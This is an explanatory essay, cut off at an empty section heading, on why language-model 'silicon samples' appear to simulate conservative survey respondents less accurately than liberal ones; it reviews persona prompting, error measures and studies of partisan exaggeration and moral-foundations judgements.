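# Why language models simulate conservative survey respondents less accurately than liberal ones

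## What is a simulated respondent, and how is its accuracy measured?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word in a text is. If the text is a description of a person followed by a survey question, the likely next words are an answer. A simulated respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey as a described person or group would, and a set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample. Survey researchers use silicon samples to test questionnaires before giving them to people and to get a first estimate of opinion in groups that are hard to recruit. Some also use them instead of human respondents.

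Much of this work concerns American politics, where many studies have found that simulated Republicans or conservatives match their human counterparts less well than simulated Democrats or liberals do. Researchers use "match" to mean several different things, and how much we can learn from the finding depends on which meaning they use.

### From a person to a prompt

Huang and Lee (2026) give a typical example of the procedure in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. For each of 340 people who had answered a national survey in 2022, they wrote a short description, called the persona prompt, that gave the person's sex, age, education, family income, religion and party identification. They told the model that it was this person being interviewed in 2022, then asked whether vaccines are safe. The model had to answer with a single number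 on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. They repeated the query ten times per person and compared the most common answer with the real person's answer.

Two people whose profiles list the same six facts get the same prompt even if they disagree, so even an ideal model would make some errors. To estimate how much error is unavoidable, Huang and Lee fitted an ordinary regression to the same six facts and tested it on people left out of the fitting. On vaccine safety, the regression was off by an average of 0.70 answer categories. They also tested three language models on two questions, and the language model had a larger error than the regression in five of the six combinations.

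### Silicon sampling

The method took its name and much of its design from *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They argued that GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, contains many biases, each tied to a kind of person, rather than the one uniform bias that most critics described. They also argued that a suitable description can select the right one. Algorithmic fidelity is their term for how closely a model's patterns of ideas and attitudes mirror those of real subgroups. They were therefore claiming more than accuracy on national averages, but they did not expect any single simulated person to answer exactly as the real one had.

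The reasoning fits in one line. Let V be a vote and B a person's background. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V given B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the electorate, so a model's implicit P(B) is wrong. Silicon sampling replaces it with the backgrounds of real respondents from a representative survey. This corrects the mix of people but not P(V given B), which still comes from the model. A partisan accuracy gap is an error in P(V given B), since the model's answers are less accurate given a Republican background than given a Democratic one.

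Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for a model. Readers should be unable to tell its answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer the persona from the answers. The answers should also follow naturally from the prompt, and the relations between attitudes, traits and behaviour should match those in human data. In one test, GPT-3 wrote short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. Human judges thought 61.2 percent of its lists were written by people, compared with 61.7 percent of the lists that people had written. In another test, GPT-3 was given a respondent's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The associations between questions were close in strength to those in the human data.

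The best-known test compared GPT-3's predictions of respondents' presidential votes in 2012, 2016 and 2020 with the votes they reported. Across the whole sample, the two matched for 85, 87 and 89 percent of respondents. Agreement was 97 percent each year for strong partisans, but that figure combines strong Democrats and strong Republicans, with no separate figure for either party. Agreement was 95, 95 and 97 percent for liberals, and 84, 86 and 89 percent for conservatives.

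This looks like an early partisan accuracy gap, but I would not rely on it. Nearly all the liberals voted Democratic, so a model that predicted a Democratic vote for every liberal would score very well. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, reverses the order, with values of 0.59, 0.66 and 0.71 for conservatives and 0.43, 0.25 and 0.51 for liberals. The published figures for 2012 imply chance agreement of about 91 percent among liberals and 61 percent among conservatives. However, Argyle and colleagues warn that kappa becomes unreliable when almost everyone in a group gives the same answer, as the liberals did here.

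### The surveys

Most of the human answers come from three American surveys, including the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the General Social Survey (GSS). Argyle and colleagues used the ANES, which has run since 1948. Its interviewers question people before and after presidential elections about parties, candidates, issues and their own vote, according to *American National Election Study (ANES) Series*, a page from ICPSR, the social science data archive that distributes the surveys. Huang and Lee used the GSS, which has tracked the attitudes and behaviour of American adults since 1972. *About the GSS*, published by NORC, the research organisation that runs the survey, describes personal interviews with a full-probability sample, meaning that chance alone decides who is invited.

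Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, by contrast, is a standing online panel, created in 2014, whose members take surveys repeatedly. Pew's *What is the American Trends Panel (ATP)?* puts its size at more than 10,000 randomly selected adults. The panel matters here mainly as the source of OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions from 15 of its polls, with the answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) assembled OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, and many later studies reuse it.

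Studies define "Republican" differently. OpinionQA uses the party people name when asked. Huang and Lee used a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican and counted only the last two points as Republican, which puts independents who lean Republican in the middle group. "Conservative" refers to ideology, which is a separate question. Some conservatives are not Republicans, so the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals may differ in size from the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

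### Three ways to write a persona

Santurkar and colleagues also set out the three persona formats that most later work follows. In the question-and-answer format, the prompt includes an earlier survey question about party, in Pew's wording, with "Republican" marked as the answer. The biographical format uses a short, free-text, first-person description of the respondent, following Argyle and colleagues. In the third format, the model is instructed to pretend to be a Republican. Each format can include one label or many facts about the respondent.

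The three formats give different results, so researchers have to decide how to use them. Santurkar and colleagues tried all three on every question and kept whichever came closest to the human answers, so their steering scores show a model's best performance. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, assigned a format to each simulated respondent at random, which gives a more typical result. Layout also affects accuracy. When Huang and Lee presented the same six facts as a labelled list instead of sentences, the simulated answers moved closer to the real distribution for every model on both questions.

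Some studies use simulated respondents who aren't based on real individuals. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) invented respondents by drawing race, age, party and five other traits from the group's overall figures. In the 2020 ANES data, 58.9 percent of voters had chosen Biden, and his share in ten such samples ranged from 56.6 to 58.0 percent. This method is inexpensive and needs no individual records. But because each trait is drawn separately, some invented respondents will have combinations of traits that are rare among real people, and none has a human counterpart to check against.

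### Base models and alignment tuning

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or please a reader. Alignment tuning turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on demonstrations of good replies, train it towards the kinds of replies that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or use written principles in place of some of the human ratings. Different people influence each stage: those who wrote the training text in pretraining, and the raters and the company's own staff in tuning. Argyle and colleagues used the original GPT-3, a base model. Most later studies use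 tuned models, so they are not direct replications of the early ones.

### Reading the answers

Researchers can read a model's answer in more than one way, and the choice affects the result a good deal. Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities the model gave to its next token, which is a word or piece of a word and here is the letter of an answer option. They took the probability of each letter, ignored every other continuation, and rescaled the numbers to add up to one, which gave them a full distribution from one query. If A, B, C and D get 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the model's distribution is 50, 25, 17 and 8 percent.

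The alternative is repeated sampling, which means asking the question many times and counting the answers. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a study of simulated cultural tastes, drew 15 to 30 answers for each real respondent. Researchers hope the spread of answers will reflect the spread of opinion among people of that description, but with tuned models it often does not. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) put the same question to the same persona 50 times, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 57 percent of the pairs of persona and question, the answer never changed.

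Token probabilities are concentrated in the same way. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) measured the share of a distribution that would have to move to match the human one. The share was 55 percent for GPT-4's token probabilities, but only 36 percent for an even spread over all the options, which uses no information about the group. When they asked GPT-4 to write out its estimate of the group's percentages, the share fell to 23 percent.

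So asking for percentages works better, but it measures what a model can report about Republicans rather than how a simulated Republican will answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two readings in three models and found that the most likely answer differed on 37 percent of questions. A study that asks for percentages may therefore find a different partisan gap from one that simulates respondents, or no gap, even in the same model.

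### Individuals and distributions

Individual accuracy is how closely each simulated answer matches the answer of the real person described in the persona prompt. Distributional accuracy is how closely the share of simulated respondents giving each answer matches the share of real ones. If 20 percent of real Republicans strongly agree with a statement, about 20 percent of simulated Republicans should too. A silicon sample can have high distributional accuracy but low individual accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark built on two large surveys, found that models came close to the human distribution on GSS questions when the prompt asked for a distribution, but predicted individual answers less accurately than simple statistical predictors did. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. In *Validating LLM-Generated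 Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), a Claude model had the smallest individual errors of the language models, while a GPT model best matched several features of the distribution.

Kumagae and Kaneko add a stricter standard by judging a respondent's answers to a hundred questions together. Under the study's main settings, six language models produced less realistic sets of answers than a procedure that drew each answer separately from the distribution of human answers to that question. Nearly all studies of partisanship report only individual or distributional error, one question at a time.

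### Three measures of error

Number the answer categories from 1 to K. For person i, let hᵢ be the human answer and sᵢ the simulated one, with n people in all. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in answer categories:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Signed error keeps the direction. It is the simulated average minus the human average:

signed error = mean(s) − mean(h)

Wasserstein distance compares distributions. Picture each as piles of earth along the answer scale; the distance is the least earth, times steps, that one has to shift to turn one set of piles into the other. On a single scale there is a simple formula. Write S(k) and H(k) for the shares of simulated and human respondents who chose category k or lower. Then

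W = Σ |S(k) − H(k)|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because answer options have an order. If everyone answered "a great deal", predicting "a fair amount" is less wrong than predicting "not at all", but measures that ignore order treat the two as equally wrong. Their score is 1 − W/(K − 1), averaged over questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

In an invented example, ten Republicans answer a survey item on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 5 (most conservative). Two choose 3, six choose 4 and two choose 5. The table compares their answers with those of four simulated versions of the same ten people.

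| Group | Chose 3 | Chose 4 | Chose 5 | Average | MAE | Wasserstein | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Republicans | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Too moderate | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Too extreme | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| All alike | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right shares, wrong people | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the too-moderate group, six of the ten people come out one category too liberal, including both who chose 5 and four of those who chose 4. The mean absolute error is therefore 0.6. For the Wasserstein distance, 60 percent of the simulated group chose 3 or lower, compared with 20 percent of the real group, and 100 percent chose 4 or lower, compared with 80 percent. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6. In the too-extreme group, six people come out one category too conservative, so both measures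 are again 0.6.

Mean absolute error and Wasserstein distance are the same for these two groups, and both score 0.85 on the measure used by Santurkar and colleagues. If simulated Democrats had an error of 0.3 on the same item, the partisan accuracy gap would be 0.3 in either case, but the causes would be quite different. A model whose own left-leaning opinion influenced the persona would produce the moderate Republicans, while a model that relied on a stereotype of Republicans would produce the extreme ones. Only the signed error distinguishes the two groups, and not every study reports it. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), for instance, reports the absolute difference between the averages, which omits the direction.

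Signed error is also insufficient by itself. In the all-alike group, everyone holds the typical Republican view, so the signed error is zero even though the disagreement among real Republicans has vanished. This is also a form of exaggeration, and detecting it requires a measure of spread or a Wasserstein distance. In the last row, the model has swapped the answers of people who chose 3 and people who chose 5, so the share giving each answer is correct, but the individual errors are the largest in the table.

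When all three measures use the same people and the same answers, the size of the signed error is never larger than the Wasserstein distance, which is never larger than the mean absolute error. On the vaccine question, Huang and Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini erred by 0.67 towards agreement and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.56 towards disagreement. Each model's Wasserstein distance equalled the size of its signed error, so practically all of the distortion was in one direction. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a signed error of only 0.05 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.38, because it put 63 percent of its respondents into a single category.

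### A model's own answers and its answers as someone else

Researchers can also ask a model a survey question without giving it a persona. Its answers are then its default opinion, which Santurkar and colleagues measure separately from steering, which means using a persona prompt to try to move a model's answers towards a group's. Liu and colleagues point out that without steering, a model returns the same distribution of answers whichever group it is compared with. If that distribution is closer to Democratic opinion than to Republican opinion, and default opinions often lean left, the model will match Democrats better even though it has not been asked to simulate either group.

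Suppose that on the invented item real Democrats average 2.0, real Republicans average 4.0, and the model's default is 2.5, which is 0.5 from Democrats and 1.5 from Republicans. If a Republican persona moves the model's average to 3.9, the model simulates Republicans well, even though its default is far from them. If the persona moves the average only to 3.2, the remaining error of −0.8 is in the direction of the default, so a pull towards the default is a plausible cause. If the persona moves the average to 4.6, the model overshoots real Republicans, and a simple pull towards the default cannot explain the error.

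## Are simulated conservatives more exaggerated than simulated liberals?

Researchers often call a simulated Republican a caricature when it gives more extreme answers than real Republicans do. They also use the word for two other faults, and a model can have any one of the three without the others.

In the earlier example of ten Republicans, the simulated group that averaged 4.6 instead of 4.0 was too extreme, and the group in which everyone answered 4 was too uniform. A model that writes posts or comments can also overuse group markers, which are the slogans, hashtags, emojis and stock phrases that readers recognise a group by. A simulated Republican who ends every post with #MAGA may still have exactly the same views as the real person. Markers appear only in free text, so numbered survey answers can show that views are too extreme or too uniform but not that markers are overused.

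All of these faults can affect both parties. The partisan accuracy gap is one party's error minus the other's, so it is zero if a model makes simulated Democrats and Republicans too extreme by the same amount. Exaggeration can make simulated Republicans less accurate than simulated Democrats only if it is greater for Republicans.

### Scoring caricature without human data

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced one of the first methods for measuring caricature in simulations and gave an early sign that conservatives might be caricatured more than liberals. Its definition comes from writing about drawn caricatures, which exaggerate the features that set their subject apart from other people. Cheng and colleagues call this distinctiveness individuation, and they score it separately from exaggeration.

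The test starts with three sets of 100 texts, all written by GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. If the persona is a conservative person and the topic is personal care and style, the target set contains comments written as a conservative person posting about that topic on an online forum. The prompt for the topic-only set keeps the topic but mentions only "a person", and the prompt for the persona-only set specifies a conservative person but no topic.

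The researchers score individuation by converting every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They train a classifier on 80 percent of the target and topic-only texts to predict which set a text came from, then test it on the other 20 percent. If its accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing, the test ends, because nobody could recognise the persona from the comments.

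Exaggeration takes more steps. The researchers find the words that are significantly more common in the persona-only texts than in the topic-only texts, and the reverse. In this example the persona words include "government", "values", "responsibility" and "traditional", and the topic words include "style", "skincare" and "products". They average the embeddings of the sentences containing each word, average again over the words at each end, and subtract the topic end from the persona end. The result is a direction, V, that runs from talk about the topic to talk about being conservative. Let c be the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and V, which measures how closely the two directions agree. Then

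exaggeration = [c(target) − c(topic-only)] / [c(persona-only) − c(topic-only)].

A score of 0 means the simulated conservative's comments on skincare are as much about skincare as anyone else's, and a score of 1 means they read like the model's general statement of conservatism. For example, if c is 0.1 for the topic-only texts, 0.5 for the persona-only texts and 0.2 for the target, the score is 0.25.

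Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas. In the forum setting, the conservative persona had one of the five highest average exaggeration scores, along with the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. It was also in the top five when GPT-4 answered open-ended versions of Pew survey questions. The liberal persona was not in the top five in either setting.

The researchers also simulated a Republican or Democratic Twitter user posting about one of 30 politicians and social groups. Republican personas had higher average exaggeration, meaning their posts were closer to the model's generic Republican. But the classifier recognised Democratic personas more easily, giving them higher individuation, at 0.94 against 0.88. The researchers' definition of a caricature requires both exaggeration and individuation, and each party scored higher on one.

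Exaggeration was highest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and fell as topics became more specific. It was about as low on the survey questions as on the specific forum topics. A simulated conservative's mention of limited government in a discussion of skincare is therefore weak evidence of how the same persona would answer a survey question about taxes.

A more serious limitation is that no human wrote any of the texts. The score compares GPT-4's simulated conservatives with GPT-4's own defaults, so it can't show whether real conservatives bring up their values less often. Each persona is also scored on its own axis, with its own zero and one, so Republican and Democratic scores are only loosely comparable. The result is best read as a first report on one model from 2023. Later researchers have compared simulations with what real people wrote or answered.

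### Simulated users of X

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) included that human comparison in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*. They selected 1,186 users with at least 50 tweets each from a public dataset of 21 million interactions on X (formerly Twitter) about the 2024 presidential election. They then had a simulated version of each user reply to the same tweets the real user had replied to. They used a larger and a smaller model each from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3), the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

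Each model received two kinds of prompt. The leaning-only prompt gave the user's political leaning as a number between −1 (Democratic) and +1 (Republican). The history prompt gave the user's username, profile text and 30 of their past tweets, but not their leaning. A classifier then labelled every reply, human or simulated, as pro-Democratic, neutral or pro-Republican.

To measure whether a simulated user was too partisan, Nudo and colleagues defined a score called ideological consistency. It is 1 minus the average of |C − s|/2, where C is the user's leaning and s is the leaning of a reply, each coded −1, 0 or +1. For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply counts as 1, a neutral reply as 0.5 and a pro-Democratic reply as 0. Real partisans often post neutral replies, so their consistency is below 1. A simulated user who scores higher than the real user is too partisan.

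With the leaning-only prompt, all models except the larger Gemini and Mistral ones made Republicans less consistent than the real users, which is the opposite of caricature. Results for Democrats varied by model. With the history prompt, DeepSeek's simulated Republicans went from about 45 percent pro-Republican replies to 95 percent. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models exaggerated the partisanship of both parties, while the larger Gemini model came closest to the real users. The share of neutral replies from simulated neutral users fell from 71 to 13 percent.

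Toxicity rose as well. A widely used automatic classifier rated about 5 percent of the real replies as toxic. When given only a political leaning, the models wrote few toxic replies, but with the history prompt, Google's two models wrote them more often than humans did. Nearly all the models also tended to write replies more toxic than the typical tweet among the 30 in the prompt.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricature both sides but consistently caricature right-leaning users more. Others have since repeated this conclusion, including Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. We can check it against Nudo and colleagues' figures on group markers. The table gives the percentage of replies under the history prompt that contain at least one emoji or hashtag, calculated from the published shares without one. It groups replies by their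 own leaning, not the user's.

| Replies by | Emoji, pro-Democratic | Emoji, pro-Republican | Hashtag, pro-Democratic | Hashtag, pro-Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 12.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.1 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 63.2 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| Mistral, larger | 50.8 | 44.4 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| Mistral, smaller | 81.2 | 71.5 | 82.4 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek, larger | 65.7 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 60.4 |
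| DeepSeek, smaller | 58.9 | 45.6 | 66.2 | 58.2 |

All six models overuse both markers on both sides, often at ten or more times the human rate. In every model, hashtag use exceeds the human rate by more in pro-Democratic replies, whether measured as a difference or a ratio.

The answer is less stable for emojis because it depends on the measure. From human to simulated replies, the share containing an emoji rises by more percentage points for pro-Republican replies in three models and for pro-Democratic replies in the other three. As a multiple of the human rate, the rise is larger for pro-Republican replies in all six models, because so few real pro-Republican replies contain an emoji. Gemma 3, for instance, multiplies the Republican rate by about 11 and the Democratic rate by 5. But if we count emojis per reply, the multiple is larger for pro-Democratic replies in all six models, because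 the few real pro-Republican replies with emojis contain a great many.

The human Republican figures may also contain a copying error, since the published shares of replies without an emoji and without a hashtag are both exactly 94.65 percent. Correcting it would not make the claim true for hashtags, because even if no real pro-Republican reply had contained one, the rise in percentage points would still be larger for pro-Democratic replies in every model.

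Nudo and colleagues found slightly more overuse of individual hashtags in DeepSeek's pro-Republican tweets than in its pro-Democratic ones, which fits the claim that simulated conservatives are more exaggerated. #MAGA was up to 10 to 15 times as frequent as among real users. However, #kamalaharris2024 was overused by a similar factor, and the rainbow emoji, which people associate with progressive views, appeared nearly 20 times as often as in real replies.

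The balance of replies, however, shifted toward the Democrats. Real users wrote 782 pro-Democratic, 1,234 pro-Republican and 1,877 neutral replies. With the history prompt, every model wrote at least 1,640 pro-Democratic replies and at most 1,130 pro-Republican ones. These counts don't identify whose replies changed, but they are hard to reconcile with a distortion that mainly affects the right. Although the study is good evidence that long political histories produce caricatures, it is weak evidence that conservatives are caricatured more than liberals.

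### Views that are too extreme

Feeling thermometers measure extremity more directly, by asking people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Michailidis and colleagues describe an earlier study in which personas built from ANES respondents answered such questions. Their overall averages resembled the human averages, but within subgroups the personas were more partisan than real respondents. The exaggeration was clearest among simulated Democrats, who rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did, though simulated Republicans were also more partisan than real ones.

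*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found the same pattern in environmental attitudes. In the experiment, people talked to chatbots playing a Democrat or a Republican, and both chatbots expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented.

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models exaggerate the differences between the parties. It used ten ANES questions, most with seven-point scales, on subjects such as health insurance, abortion and defence spending. Real Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on each scale. Six models and, separately, a group of human respondents then placed the two parties on the same scales.

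The analysis rests on an idea from psychology, that stereotypes often start from a real difference and stretch it. Let R and D be the average self-placements of real Republicans and Democrats, with higher numbers more conservative. The predicted Republican position is

predicted R = R + γ(R − D).

A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a γ of 1 means it overshoots by the full real distance between the parties. Suppose real Republicans average 4.5 and real Democrats 3.5. The human guesses had an average γ of 0.44, which would put Republicans at 4.9. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which would put Republicans between 5.1 and 6.2. The models therefore exaggerated more than people did, though γ varied a good deal between questions.

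Jeoung and colleagues also examined the source of the exaggeration. An answer can be typical of a group because most members give it, or distinctive because members give it far more often than outsiders do. Few people of Irish descent have red hair, for example, but it is much more common among them than among other people, so it comes to mind when people think of the Irish. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4 and the most distinctive was 6, and GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 2.0 points too far to the right. On the general liberal-conservative scale, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer, and GPT-3.5's error was only 0.9 points.

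They then estimated how strongly this pull towards distinctive answers affected each party. On these questions, the estimate was larger for Democrats in all six models. But its standard deviation across questions was larger than the estimate in every case, so the result is far from proving that models stereotype Democrats more. For Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the published Republican estimates also match those models' γ values almost to the digit, which may be another copying error. The pattern was less regular on a questionnaire about moral values that the same researchers used.

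Two features of the design inflate the measured exaggeration. First, the models were asked to place the parties, but their answers were compared with where ordinary partisans placed themselves, and a party may be more extreme than its voters. Comparing the models' answers with human guesses accounts for this, since people were asked the same question. Second, and harder to account for, the survey file pools answers from several decades, and Democrats and Republicans were closer together on many issues in the earlier ones, so a model that correctly described the parties of the 2020s would appear to exaggerate.

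### Views that are too uniform

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, avoided both problems by matching each simulated respondent to a real one. Their surveys were an online poll on policy questions, the 2024 GSS and a study of opinions on federal spending. Each persona prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The researchers then divided each statistic for the simulated respondents by the same statistic for the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the two match.

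| Model | Surveys | Distance between party averages | Spread within a party | Share of variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 | 1.39–1.84 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.46–3.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 3 | 1.56–1.76 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.21–4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

For comparison, two separate samples of real people differed by at most a factor of 1.2 on any of these.

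The last column combines the other two. If two parties of equal size have averages 1 point apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, the variance between the parties is 0.5² = 0.25 and the variance within them is 1, so party explains 0.25/1.25, or 20 percent, of the total variance. If the distance between the averages doubles and the standard deviations halve, the variance between the parties becomes 1 and the variance within them becomes 0.25, so party explains 80 percent. Either change alone would raise the share to 50 percent.

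Correlations between personas' opinions on unrelated subjects were also too strong, at 1.6 to 4.6 times those among real people. For example, a persona that took the liberal side on climate policy was much more likely to take the liberal side on veterans' health care than a real person who held the same view on climate. Bang and colleagues connect this to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue and only the politically engaged hold a consistent ideology. By that standard, the models simulate too many people with consistent ideologies.

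Even after the researchers adjusted the answers so that every question matched the national percentages, correlations between answers on different subjects were still 1.5 times the human level for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma on the policy poll. A silicon sample can therefore reproduce a poll's headline results and still misrepresent Democrats and Republicans.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models, exaggerated the most on every statistic. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, so the result does not establish that exaggeration grows with capability. It does show that a more capable model can still exaggerate. These ratios combine the two parties, so they measure overall exaggeration but not which party is exaggerated more. Bang and colleagues propose giving each persona stable departures from its party's line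 as a remedy.

### Which parts of a persona make it hyper-partisan

Michailidis and colleagues examined which statements in a persona cause the errors. They built personas from respondents to the 2020 ANES by turning each survey answer into an instruction. One persona is a 32-year-old Californian who is "a strong Democrat", voted for Joe Biden, considers herself slightly liberal and likes wine tasting. Each persona is also described as loving any group the respondent rated 90 or more on the feeling thermometer and hating any group rated 10 or less.

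The researchers first removed the love and hate lists, then also the party label, and finally the past vote. They kept ideology, demographics, hobbies and the problems the respondent considered most important. They tested four models, and they present the main results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and report consistent results for the other three.

With the full persona, the difference between an agent's warmth towards its own party and towards the other party was 15 points larger than in humans. Removing the love and hate lists brought it down to the human value, and also removing the party label and the vote brought it below that. The lists matter so much here because they come from the same thermometer ratings that the agent has to reproduce, with a rating of 90 turned into an instruction to love.

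Given full personas, all Democratic agents described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and all Republican agents described Democrats the same way. Removing the loves and hates had almost no effect on these judgements of character, which softened only when the researchers also removed the party label. The label also determined whom agents said they would follow on social media. Agents of both parties preferred their own party as strongly as the scale allowed.

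Removing the love and hate lists left this preference unchanged. When the researchers removed more statements, a difference between the parties emerged, and it widened as they continued. Without the lists, the party label and the vote, 46.0 percent of Democratic agents would follow an opponent, compared with 22.4 percent of Republican agents. In an observational study of Twitter users in 2012, 33 percent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 percent of conservatives followed liberals. Compared with those users, both groups of agents were too open, Republicans by 2 points and Democrats by 13, so the lower Republican figure does not suggest a caricature of closed-minded Republicans. The comparison is imperfect because the 2012 users all followed politicians and were probably stronger partisans than most. Michailidis and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which Democrats and Republicans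 favoured their own side equally.

The exaggeration also appeared in a simulated social network, where 500 agents read posts, shared them and chose whom to follow. With full personas, almost no ties formed between the parties. Removing partisan statements from the agents' public profiles changed little, but removing them from the private personas brought the share of ties between the parties close to the 21.5 percent that another study found among American state legislators on Twitter. No version of the persona matched all the human benchmarks.

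Michailidis and colleagues suggest salience as the explanation. A survey asks for opinions even on things the respondent hardly thinks about, and every answer becomes a standing instruction in the persona. Political polarisation stayed the same when they padded the personas with an unrelated opinion, giving half the agents the line "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". Salience would also explain the results on X, where the history prompt was 30 tweets from a dataset about an election. In both studies the political material made agents of both parties more partisan.

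### How much is specific to conservatives

Jeoung and colleagues found that, averaged over the ten ANES questions, GPT-4 placed Democrats about 1.46 points too far to the left and Republicans about 0.46 points too far to the right. These errors can be roughly divided into an outward push, e, and a leftward tilt, t, each the same size for both parties. Then e + t = 1.46 and e − t = 0.46, so e = 0.96 and t = 0.50. On these figures, the shared exaggeration is about twice the size of the tilt, and there is no additional exaggeration specific to Republicans. The tilt may not come from the model, because the pooled surveys include many conservative Southern Democrats from earlier decades, who would make any description of today's Democrats look too liberal.

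These numbers come from one model and a task that asks about parties, so they will not transfer to simulated respondents in general. But their direction agrees with most of the evidence that compares simulated responses with human ones. Both parties are heavily exaggerated, and where they differ, Democrats are the more exaggerated side at least as often as Republicans. The best evidence that simulated conservatives are more exaggerated is still the 2023 finding about free text on broad topics, which included no comparison with human responses.

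If that is right, exaggeration reduces the accuracy of simulated Republicans, but no more than it does for simulated Democrats. It can also hide a leftward bias that affects both parties. In the GPT-4 figures, this bias cancels about half of the exaggeration for Republicans and adds to it for Democrats, so GPT-4 places Republicans more accurately than Democrats.

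## Do models misjudge conservative moral views, and do people?

A model can misjudge conservatives' moral views as well as their policy opinions. Psychologists have asked people for their own moral views and for their guesses about the views of a typical liberal or conservative, so we can compare the models' mistakes with people's stereotypes.

### Five moral concerns

According to Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed in the 2000s, moral judgements draw on five basic concerns. These are harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust, chastity and the sacred. Researchers measure them with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In the first part, people rate how relevant considerations are, such as whether someone was cruel, when they decide what is right or wrong. In the second, they rate their agreement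 with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5, and a person's score for each concern is the average of their answers about it.

American liberals give much more weight to harm and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), liberals scored 3.8 on both harm and fairness, averaged over the two parts of the questionnaire, but only 2.0 to 2.4 on the other three. Conservatives scored between 3.0 and 3.2 on everything except loyalty, where they scored 2.5. The difference between the groups may be smaller than psychologists first thought. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) cites a large replication project that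 found a difference of 0.29 standard deviations for loyalty, authority and purity, compared with 0.43 in the original study.

Psychologists also disagree about whether the questionnaire measures five separate concerns and whether it works equally well for everyone. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) cites critics who dispute the number of concerns, think the questions are biased, or found that the theory's predictions replicate poorly in Black samples. It also cites a study that found the five-part structure stable across cultures. For language models, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that answers vary too little and that scores lack the expected relations to one another. These are good reasons not to say that a model has a morality of its own, but they matter less for simulation, where we only need to know whether a model answers the questions as conservatives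 do.

### Labels and biographies

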